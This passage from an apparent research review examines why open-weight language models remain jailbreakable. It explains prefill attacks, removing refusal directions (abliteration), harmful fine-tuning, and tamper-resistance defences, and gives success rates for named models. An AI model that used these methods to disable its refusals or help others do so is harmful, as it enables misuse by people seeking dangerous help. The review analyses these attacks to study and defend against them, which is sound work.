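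This diagnosis, known as shallow safety alignment, explains why several attacks work. Prefilling supplies the opening directly, and in the study a few prefilled tokens raised the models' share of harmful answers from almost none to more than half. Automatic searches for adversarial text usually look for a string that makes a cooperative opening more likely. Asking repeatedly can also work if the model's settings allow enough randomness, because eventually an answer starts without a refusal. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results with and without prefilling also fit this diagnosis.

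Shallow refusal is good evidence that current training leaves a large vulnerability, but weak evidence that the vulnerability can't be fixed. Prefilling barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Huawei study, and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training that keeps suppressing harmful text well past the start of a response.

### What refusal looks like inside a model

Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can sometimes link a concept to a direction, a particular combination of these numbers whose value rises when the concept is present.

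In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found a direction of this kind for refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones too. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous. The researchers also found that adversarial strings found by automatic search interfere with this direction. A prompt can therefore switch off a refusal without changing the model's other abilities.

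A single direction is too simple a description of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven sets of requests that models decline, including dangerous requests, incomplete ones and ones beyond the model's abilities. The directions for these sets differed considerably, and a few pairs were almost unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model phrased its refusal. Removing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete or unsupported requests. *Minionese* (2026) cites other work that found whole families of directions that can control refusal. The 2024 finding therefore needs correcting as a general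 account of refusal, but it holds up reasonably well for harmful requests, which are the ones that matter here.

If refusal is a fairly simple switch, something else in the model must produce the harmful answer when the switch is off. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for it in models of 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. They identified weights that contributed to harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. Zeroing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 70,000 to 140,000 in a 14-billion-parameter model, sharply reduced harmful answers under all the jailbreaks they tried. Weights identified from malware requests alone also mattered for hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answer seem to depend partly on the same weights.

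This machinery is largely separate from refusal, since disabling either one left the other mostly intact. The altered models could still recognize harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous, and further training on harmful examples largely restored their ability to comply. They had evidently kept the knowledge, as proponents of a ceiling would expect.

However, another result counts against the simplest version of their argument. Orgad and colleagues found that the weights responsible for harmful answers were much easier to separate from the rest of the model after safety training than before it. In saved versions of OLMo 3, separation that didn't depend on refusal first appeared when the developers began training on preferences. Safety training therefore reorganizes the model internally and doesn't just change the first words of an answer, though it leaves the knowledge in place.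 Developers might eventually build on this to weaken harmful generation directly, but for now the method has side effects, including worse instruction-following and more refusals of harmless questions about money. The experiment also shows only that these weights are necessary for harmful answers, not that they can produce them alone, since a model stripped of all its other weights collapses.

### A proof that some prompt will work

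Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, try to prove that such failures are unavoidable. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one harmful and one well behaved:

P(s) = a × P−(s) + (1 − a) × P+(s)

Here s is any piece of text, P−(s) is the probability that the harmful source would produce it, and P+(s) is the corresponding probability for the well-behaved source. The number a is the weight of the harmful source before any prompt. Refusal training reduces a to a very small value, but the theorem assumes that a never reaches zero.

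A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule. After a prompt s,

odds of the harmful source = a ÷ (1 − a) × P−(s) ÷ P+(s)

If the prompt is text that the harmful source would be more likely to produce, the odds shift towards that source, and the model's next words increasingly come from it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In a simplified version, each word of the prompt adds the same amount b to the log-odds, so after n words

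ln(odds) = ln(a ÷ (1 − a)) + n × b

The odds are even when this equals zero, which happens at

n = ln((1 − a) ÷ a) ÷ b

Suppose b is 0.1, so that each word is about 10.5% more likely under the harmful source. If a is one in a million, the attacker needs about 138 words. If the developer makes the harmful source another million times less likely, the attacker needs about 276.

| Initial weight of the harmful source | Words needed if b = 0.05 | If b = 0.1 | If b = 0.5 |
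|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 138 | 69 | 14 |
| One in a million | 276 | 138 | 28 |
| One in a trillion | 553 | 276 | 55 |

This is discouraging for developers because the prompt length an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as a shrinks. At b = 0.1, each thousandfold reduction in a forces the attacker to add only 69 words, and raising the chance of success from 50% to 99% takes another 46. Limiting prompt length doesn't help much either. If a model accepts prompts of 100,000 words, a would have to be below 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰ for the limit to stop the attack.

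The theorem itself counts sentences. Wolf and colleagues write β for a lower bound on the average amount that each further sentence from the harmful source adds to the log-odds. They prove that a prompt of

(1 ÷ β) × (ln(1/a) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model's average behaviour within ε of the harmful source's worst guaranteed level. From experiments with Llama models, they suggest that ln(1/a) might be between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. For a sentence of twenty words, that would be 0.25 to 1 per word, so b = 0.1 is a cautious choice.

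The harmful source can't be extracted from a real model, so the experiment used a substitute, a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat trained to behave badly. When the ordinary chat model was given text written by this copy, its predictions moved towards the copy's. Based on the fitted values, this shift should have taken about three sentences, which was close to what happened. The behaviours tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are attitudes, so the experiment gives only indirect support for the theorem's relevance to requests about weapons or hacking.

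The same reasoning applies to some common defences. A protective system message means the attacker needs a longer prompt, roughly in proportion to the length of the message. Refusals earlier in a conversation also help the defender, because they are text that the well-behaved source would produce. Generating several answers and choosing the best helps little. With β = 5, choosing the best of 100 answers adds less than one sentence to the prompt the attacker needs.

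Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training might lower α while raising β. They estimated that β was about five times as large for the trained chat model as for the model before safety training. If the training had also reduced α from one in a thousand to one in a trillion, the required prompt would have become slightly shorter.

### Disputes about the assumptions

Any probability distribution can be divided into a better and a worse part, so treating a model as a mixture is not a strong assumption. The stronger assumption is that each extra sentence keeps adding evidence for the harmful part. Suppose instead that the first word adds 0.1 to the log-odds and every later word adds 1% less than the one before. Then even an endless prompt adds only 10 in total. A harmful part that starts at one in a million needs 13.8 to reach even odds, so it never does. Wolf and colleagues show that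 their approach can tolerate some slower kinds of decline, but no one can tell which kind a real model has.

The assumption looks most doubtful for text in the user's message. Refusal training contains many conversations in which the model refuses a terrible request. Such requests should therefore be fairly common under the well-behaved source too, and seeing one would be little evidence for the harmful source. The start of a harmful answer would be stronger evidence, because the well-behaved source would hardly ever produce it. This would explain why prefilling is so effective for its length, and it suggests that the theorem describes prefilling better than it describes ordinary jailbreaks.

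Two later proofs avoid this mixture but rely on other strong assumptions. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) divide a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous device, and a query, which is the wording around it. They assume the attacker can change only the query. They prove that jailbreaks can't be prevented if safety training leaves harmful answers among the model's possible outputs, but that condition is already a large part of what critics would dispute. They also propose a small change to the usual training objective that made models safer on two standard sets of attacks without lowering a general performance score, so they found room for improvement below the ceiling they argue for.

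Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, study small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. These changes move the model from refusing towards answering while it still interprets the request as harmful. Some sources of these changes are built into the standard architecture. To remove their effect, the parts of the network that do most of the useful computation would have to compensate for them while still supporting helpful answers. They conclude that safety and usefulness conflict under conditions they state. A prompt consists of whole tokens, so a change that exists mathematically may not match anything a person can type, although their experiments suggest that adding tokens gives an attacker more options.

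A more practical objection is that a working prompt may exist but be too expensive to find. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) note that attacks based on optimization or on other language models cost a lot in computing and API fees. Attacks designed by hand are cheaper but tend to reuse the same patterns, which makes them easier to detect.

The reply is that only one person has to pay to find a jailbreak. Others can then copy the prompt, as FAR.AI did with the public jailbreak it used on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Self-hosting also removes most of the risk of detection. However, FAR.AI's high cost estimates for the two strongest closed models suggest that cost can be a real defence, at least while the developer also controls the system around the model.

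### Models that recognize the attempt

The theorem also doesn't seem to account for a model treating a suspicious prompt as a reason to be careful. Some evidence suggests that models have the information they would need to do this. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signs of harmfulness become clearer as a harmful answer continues. They are clearest at the special tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, which the researchers inserted partway through the answer. *Minionese* describes a 2025 experiment by Zhao and colleagues that separated a model's internal representation of harm from its representation of refusal. Under some jailbreaks, the model still represented the request as harmful but answered it anyway.

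If that were true of most jailbreaks, developers would mainly need to get models to act on what they already detect. That would be encouraging, because long adversarial prompts could then work against the attacker. In the formula above, b could be close to zero or even negative for some kinds of text.

But some attacks seem to interfere with recognition as well. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) compared types of jailbreak and found that the effective ones noticeably weakened the internal feature for harmfulness in most of the models it examined. Both findings could be right for different attacks. A role-play prompt might make a request seem less harmful, for example, while a prefilled opening might leave the judgement intact and only block the refusal. Refusal rates can't show whether a model failed to recognize harm or recognized it and answered anyway, but *Refusing Everything Looks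 Safe* (2026) points out that these two problems need opposite remedies. The first calls for more or better safety data, and the second for a stronger connection between recognizing harm and refusing.

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, tried strengthening that connection in six models of 4 billion to 8 billion parameters. They identified the parts that respond to harmful words, the parts that carry the signal onwards and the parts that produce the refusal, then amplified all three. Under attacks that use automatically optimized strings, the share of safe answers rose from 43.2% to 69.7% on average, while accuracy on four ordinary benchmarks fell by only 1.7%. Strengthening the connection helped a lot without any further training, but it still left about three in ten answers unsafe. Larger models may recognize more attacks, but the researchers didn't test any.

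### What the theorem leaves open about real attackers

Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt exists, but their way of constructing it requires text from the model's harmful source, which no attacker can access. Their experiment shows that a substitute works, but it has to be a model that already behaves harmfully. An attacker who has such a model with the same abilities as the target doesn't need to jailbreak the target. The construction would be useful mainly to an attacker with a weak harmful model and a much stronger target. The experiment didn't test that case, because it used two versions of the same model.

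The lengths in the theorem are also upper limits on how long a prompt needs to be. The formula might give 276 words when 20 would be enough, so a developer can't use it to show that a model is safe against short prompts. An attacker can't use it to estimate how long a search will take either, because it doesn't cover how to find the prompt.

Another gap is that the theorem measures how well or badly behaved the next sentence is, without requiring that sentence to be accurate or the sentences after it to add up to instructions that work. A model with no detailed knowledge of a pathogen could move entirely to its harmful source and still write nonsense. Filtering the pretraining data is therefore a partial way around the theorem, at least for knowledge that the filter removes and the user doesn't supply.

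The proof also applies equally to strong and weak models, so it can't explain why Seed-OSS failed so much more often than Qwen3-Next under the same prefilled text. Even if every model has some prompt that defeats it, the lowest achievable failure rate against attacks that people can find could be far below the rates FAR.AI measured for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

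## The view that changeable weights matter more than prompts

Lowering the failure rate against adversarial prompts would do little to stop people who run an open-weight model themselves, because they can also write the opening of the model's answer, train the model further, or edit its weights so that it no longer refuses (abliteration). The developer can't prevent any of this after release, and can't recall or patch the copies that people already have. Some researchers conclude that tests with adversarial prompts miss the main risk from open-weight models.

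They can accept that better training reduces jailbreaks, and they don't need to settle whether it has a ceiling. Their point is that someone who controls the weights can pick whichever method works best, so

success rate with the weights = highest rate that any available method achieves ≥ rate that prompts achieve

Suppose that adversarial prompts can get a model to answer 60% of harmful requests, and that further training can get it to answer 95%. If the developer improves the refusals until prompts work on only 5%, but does nothing about further training, an attacker with the weights can still get answers to 95%.

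CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls its safeguard results "a lower bound" because they cover misuse through prompting alone. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's malicious cyber requests, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. That would be fairly reassuring for a closed model, but it doesn't show how an altered copy of GLM-5.2 would behave, and CAISI didn't test one. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* similarly criticizes refusal tests for examining only the released version of a model.

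The success rate of prompt attacks is a lower bound on what an attacker who can also change the weights could achieve, and it can be close to the true figure or far below it. A public jailbreak worked on every request that FAR.AI sent to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so changing the weights could hardly raise the success rate. The argument that changeable weights matter more than prompts therefore matters most for models that resist adversarial prompts well.

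### Writing the start of the answer

Prefilling leaves the weights unchanged but usually requires control over how the model runs. The broadest evidence comes from *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), a FAR.AI study published in February. It tested 50 models from six providers on 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each model received each request 115 times with prefilling, using five versions of each of 23 strategies, and 115 times without it for comparison. An attempt succeeded only if two separate safety classifiers both judged that the response gave substantial help.

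In the first column of figures below, a request counts as a failure if any of the 115 direct attempts succeeded. The second column shows the result for the best single strategy, with five attempts per request. In the third, a request counts as a failure if any strategy succeeded.

| Model | Direct requests | Best prefilling strategy | Any prefilling strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
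| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 67.0% | 91.1% | 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prefilled reasoning | 0.6% | 17.3% | 25.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning skipped | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100% |

The models differ far more in the first column than in the last. When asked directly 115 times, Kimi-K2-Thinking gave harmful help on fewer than one request in ten. It did so on every request once the researchers could choose its opening words. FAR.AI's prefilling test of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that Moonshot had not fixed this weakness nine months later.

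Qwen3-Next-Thinking resisted attacks better than most models, but this finding depends on the rule that both judges must agree. The best strategy's success rate was 87.7% according to one judge and 97.2% according to the other, so they must often have flagged different responses. The model's resistance also weakened when the researchers tailored the opening to it, which raised the success rate of a single strategy from 32.4% to 54.8%. The rate rose to 83.8% when they also cut the model's reasoning short.

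OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b resisted best when it reasoned before answering, as in the Huawei study. Someone who runs the weights can make it skip the reasoning, though this reduces its abilities. Its score on a mathematics test fell by 10 to 54 percentage points under almost all the strategies. Struppek and colleagues point out that many harmful requests need facts more than reasoning. They also wrote a tailored opening that succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered the mathematics score by only 4.8 points.

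Larger models were no safer. Prefilling worked on 96.6% of requests to the smallest Llama 3 chat model (1 billion parameters) and 97.2% of requests to the largest (405 billion). In the July 2025 series of Qwen3 reasoning models, the attack's success rate rose with size, from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 84.4% at 235 billion.

These figures probably overstate how much useful help an attacker would get. The researchers counted harmful reasoning as a success even when a refusal followed it, and most of the requests were for general information rather than solutions to specialised technical problems. The researchers also didn't check whether the instructions were correct, though they expected most of the harmful answers to be largely correct because the same models are usually accurate on ordinary questions.

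### Altering the weights

In August 2026 the University of Waterloo announced in *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) that researchers had defeated the safeguards of 21 of the most popular open-weight models. The main experiments in the underlying paper, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), are narrower than this suggests. All 21 models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Some are base models, which have had little or no training to refuse, and five are research versions of a single Llama model with added defences.

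The team tested nine kinds of tampering. Most involved further training (fine-tuning) on harmful examples, but two used only harmless data, and one changed the model's internal representations while it ran. For each model and attack, the team tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Without this limit, an attack can appear to succeed by ruining the model. One attack on Qwen3-8B cut its score from 59% to 18%, and a model that damaged might comply with every request without giving much useful help.

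An automatic judge gave each answer a score between 0 and 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it was. Every model's average score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful training with a jailbreak, but ordinary training on harmful examples did almost as well.

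These models scored very differently before tampering. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model already scored 0.64, more than twice as high as its base model. After tampering, the undefended models of this size scored almost the same. So the large differences between developers, which are the best evidence that refusals can improve, may disappear once an attacker can train the model. Qwen3 models with post-training resisted tampering somewhat better than their base versions, but Llama 3 models with post-training did somewhat worse than theirs, so ordinary post-training doesn't reliably make tampering harder.

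Hossain and colleagues also ran a few tests on larger models. Training on 64 harmful examples raised Llama-3-70B's score to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. This evidence is limited, but it does not suggest that larger models are better at resisting this training.

Abliteration removes from a model's weights the internal direction that Arditi and colleagues linked to refusal, and it requires no further training. Struppek and colleagues tested publicly available abliterated models with five attempts per request. Abliterated Qwen3-Next-Thinking gave harmful help on 78.2% of requests, and abliterated gpt-oss-120b did so on 98.3%. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* reports similar results from a pilot study by Tech Against Terrorism, in which two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of requests, while refusals made up 57% of responses across all 27 models.

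The same article cites work that reduced a 70-billion-parameter model's refusals to about 1% for less than $200, and an abliteration of Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. Abliteration can damage a model's other abilities and gets harder as models grow. Few people could run the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on their own hardware. But only one person has to make an altered copy, and anyone with enough computing power could offer it as a service.

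Tampering may also matter more as models become more capable. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* compared intact and altered versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The difference in dangerous capabilities between the two versions grew with model size. This makes sense because a more capable model has more abilities for its refusals to conceal.

### Defences against further training

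Some researchers have tried to make refusals survive tampering. One of the best-known methods, TAR, rehearses the attack. During safety training, the developer repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning and adjusts the original weights so that the model would still refuse afterwards. In simplified form, it minimises

average harmfulness after simulated attacks + λ × loss of ordinary ability

where λ sets how much weight ordinary ability gets. Another method, SEAM, tries to make the attack self-defeating. Training moves the weights in the direction that most improves performance on the training examples. SEAM adjusts the model so that the direction for harmful examples is as nearly as possible the opposite of the direction for harmless ones. An attacker who trains the model to be more harmful should then make it worse at everything else.

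Developers often report that such defences withstand thousands of steps of harmful training, but independent testers have confirmed only several hundred, according to a review by Casper and colleagues cited by Hossain and colleagues. Hossain and colleagues tested seven defences on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. TAR reduced the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one Llama model and had no effect on the other two models. A version of the same Llama model released by TAR's creators had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but it scored only about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

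The defences did better against a weaker attacker. When the attack was limited to at most 64 training steps, with only 2% harmful data, a carefully tuned version of a defence called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. That might help a company that offers fine-tuning as a service and checks its customers' data, but it wouldn't stop someone with the weights, who can use as much harmful data as they like. Under the full-strength attack, scores were still at least 0.82 with every tuned defence.

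These defences also assume that the attacker will train the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used abliteration and prefilling against TAR and SEAM instead. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SEAM kept the rate of harmful answers between 0% and 2% on three sets of requests, but abliteration raised it to between 73% and 96%. TAR held up better, with abliteration raising the rate from 5% to 26% on one set. Prefilling had much less effect than in FAR.AI's study, but Kuo and colleagues tried only one fixed, generic opening.

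The abliteration figures somewhat favour the attacker, because they count a request as answered if any of up to 96 altered versions of the model answered it. However, ten versions chosen in advance achieved on average 85% of the full success rate. Kuo and colleagues then added abliteration to the attacks simulated during training, which lowered success rates by 10% to 20%. This is a real improvement, but defenders still have to anticipate every way of reaching the knowledge, because an attacker needs only one that they missed.

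### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Many supporters of this view therefore prefer to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. An attacker would then have to find the missing material and train the model on it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed public test of this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and filtered text related to biological weapons out of the data for some of them. Both versions of the filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter version deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in the final stage. The milder version did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it deleted only the flagged documents that a small classifier also judged dangerous, or 5.0% of the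 documents in that stage. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

To measure what the filtered models didn't know, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer would get 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers removed questions that models could answer from the options alone. They also tested the models on a version that didn't list the options in the prompt. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version, and their other abilities showed no apparent decline.

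The filtered models still had much less of this knowledge than an unfiltered model after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Training on harmless data didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

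This is the strongest evidence that a safeguard in the weights can survive tampering, but it has limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and a well-funded attacker could mount a much larger one. The models were small, and a larger model might learn more from whatever the filter missed. The questions test factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon. The filter also removed a lot of harmless biology.

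A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model adds less if the user could have found the information with a search engine. They also tried training on false information about biological threats, but this did little to suppress the knowledge and often raised the filtered models' scores.

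Later results are mixed. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific or engineering field, and that it has not produced lasting safeguards when it targeted a narrow scientific topic or a general tendency, such as toxic language. They add that developers rarely publish how much they filtered, which makes it hard to explain why OpenAI's filtering did so little for gpt-oss. More recently, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still good at exploiting software flaws after Moonshot reduced its cyber training, so someone who disabled its refusals would have a capable hacking tool.

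Filtering therefore looks promising for biological weapons, where developers can remove a fairly distinct body of knowledge without much harm to other uses. It looks much less promising for hacking, and for fraud or harassment, which mostly require ordinary writing skills. Developers still depend on refusals for all three.

### People who use the models as released

The main reply to this view is that most people never alter a model's weights, and many don't even download them. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, cites Mozilla's finding that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese open-weight models. OpenRouter is a marketplace where customers send requests to models hosted by other companies. A model that resists adversarial prompts can stop some of these customers from misusing it. This protection is incomplete,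 because some hosts allow prefilling and a host could choose to offer an altered model.

Prompt robustness also protects businesses that deploy open-weight models. A bank that uses one to answer customers has no reason to remove the model's refusals, and the customers can't change the weights. The same applies when a model works as an agent and reads emails an attacker may have written. In CAISI's tests, none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 in this way, although automated attacks tailored to the model were more successful. A business can still weaken its own model by accident, since fine-tuning on harmless data made the models in *TamperBench* more likely to answer harmful requests.

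How much prompt robustness reduces deliberate misuse depends on how many people would switch to an altered copy after a refusal. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who want harmful help, 90 use the model as released and ten use an altered copy that always complies. If adversarial prompts work on the released model 90% of the time, 91 people get help. If that rate falls to 10%, 19 do. But if half of the 90 then switch to the altered copy, about 60 people still get help.

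There is little evidence on how many people would switch to altered models. Thousands of altered text models are available, often on the same sites as the originals, but their number doesn't show how many people use them. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI provided practical assistance, but the article from CTC at West Point doesn't give the number that involved altered models. The evidence is clearer for image generation, where Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Those users had a strong motive and easy access to suitable models, and the same could happen with text models.

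The people who switch may also be the most determined, and some of them could do far more damage than the casual users who give up after a refusal. Prompt robustness could therefore prevent most attempts at misuse without preventing most of the harm.

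## The view that high failure rates overstate the harm

Some researchers think that attack success rates near 100% exaggerate the danger from open-weight models. Getting a model to answer a harmful request, whether through a prompt or by altering its weights, doesn't cause harm by itself. In their view, an answer adds harm only if someone uses it and it is correct, specific enough to follow and better than what that person could have found elsewhere, such as through a web search.

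A rough equation captures the argument:

added harm = people who try × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × damage per success

A model's uplift is how much it raises a person's chance of causing harm. If an amateur has a 2% chance of carrying out some attack without the model and a 3% chance with it, the uplift is one percentage point, even if the model answers every question. That increase could still matter a great deal if many people try or each success does enormous damage.

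### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They define the marginal risk of open models as how much these models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology, such as web search. For example, a model that accurately describes a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia. They also cite two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet.

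One proposed method for assessing marginal risk has six steps. The assessor first names a specific threat and the people likely to carry it out, then works out how much of this harm already happens without open models and which defences exist. The assessor next looks for evidence that open models add to the harm and considers how easily new defences could counter any increase. Finally, the assessor states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the result.

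Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexualized images of real people made without their consent, because open image models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and good defences seemed hard to find.

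They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those studies' conclusions about the danger could still be correct, but the studies don't show on their own that open models increase it. A missing comparison also isn't evidence that the risk is low. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with the alternatives. It adds that a comparison made at release can't determine how much harm will follow, partly because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

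Marginal risk can also depend on which alternative an open-weight model is compared with. A closed model is a real alternative only for someone who can get past its safeguards. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, getting past them was cheap for some closed models and much more expensive for others. If more closed models become hard to break, the marginal risk of open-weight models will rise even if the open models don't change.

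### The jailbreak tax

An attack can also make a model's answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Because few people can grade instructions for a weapon, the researchers used biology and mathematics questions with known answers and made models treat them as forbidden.

The researchers made models refuse questions in three ways. They told some models in the system message to refuse a topic, and fine-tuned others to refuse it. They also reworded school mathematics problems to mention subjects such as weapons or drug trafficking, which triggered the model's existing refusals. Strange wording might make a problem harder, so they kept only problems that the model could solve in an equally strange but harmless version, about things like unicorns and magic potions.

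The researchers then tried eight kinds of attack on three sizes of Llama 3.1 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They defined the tax as

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under attack) ÷ normal accuracy

where accuracy under attack covers only the questions that the model answered. A model that normally gets 80% right and gets 60% right under attack pays a tax of 25%.

The largest loss was 92% of a model's accuracy in mathematics. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of the school problems, so a loss of that size would leave it solving fewer than 8%. Losses were greatest under PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request until the target answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the researchers tested with its built-in refusals, lost up to 26%.

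Other attacks reduced accuracy by almost nothing, and an attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of forbidden questions and answers, largely preserved accuracy, though in one test it worked on fewer than 20% of the biology questions. Fine-tuning away the refusals preserved accuracy too. The refusal training had therefore left the models' abilities intact, and the attacks themselves caused the losses. This weakens the argument that high failure rates overstate the harm, particularly for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can choose fine-tuning over PAIR.

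The rewriting may also cause some of the loss under PAIR, because it can drop information that the target needs. Nikolić and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the second model to change only the context around the question. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, that questions chosen because they are easy to check may not represent real malicious requests.

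### Answers that only look harmful

Other researchers have examined the harmful answers directly. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that jailbreaks usually scored well below the figures reported in the papers that introduced them. CAISI has found that jailbreaks often make answers less detailed.

In *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested 28 models with 16 attack methods and checked whether the answers would work. They ran any code in an isolated environment, compared chemical and biological claims with experts' reference answers, and rejected answers that were off-topic or self-contradictory. These checks made a large difference to the success rates. For one attack on Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 80% with a simple search for refusal phrases, 26% with a trained classifier, and 14% with the full set of checks.

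Human experts also reviewed 200 of the answers. They disagreed with the classifier about 40 of the 110 answers it had counted as harmful, which leaves 70. If the same share of FAR.AI's apparent successes were not actually harmful, a success rate of 99% would fall to about 63%. The correction is probably smaller for the open-weight models of 2026, because the models that Mei and colleagues tested were much weaker. In their study, the closed models, which included GPT-4, were more likely than the open ones to produce something genuinely harmful.

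In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen2.5 models know about crime, without using jailbreaks. They based their questions about illegal drugs, weapons and financial fraud on technical manuals and underground forums. The models produced only 17% to 28% of the expected key terms in open-ended answers and scored between 41% and 62% on multiple-choice questions. Yan and colleagues conclude that a high jailbreak success rate is poor evidence of real criminal knowledge, especially since automatic judges often react to a malicious tone.

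The multiple-choice score of around 50% still reflects a fair amount of knowledge, because an answer counted only if the model chose correctly three times, with the four options in a different order each time. Random guessing would achieve this less than 2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the newer models in a further test, scored 67% to 70%. The models were also good at planning harmless tasks with the same structure as harmful ones, and the open models did about as well as GPT-4o, so a person who already has the facts the models lack could still get useful help organizing them.

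### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can try to measure a model's worst case directly, since failed attacks and weak answers may hide what the model could do. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes. The company assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a similar model from scratch. It then acted as this attacker by retraining the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with its own best training methods.

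OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, it also trained the model to search the web while reasoning and gave it specialist material, including laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes for the model to find. For hacking, it trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system.

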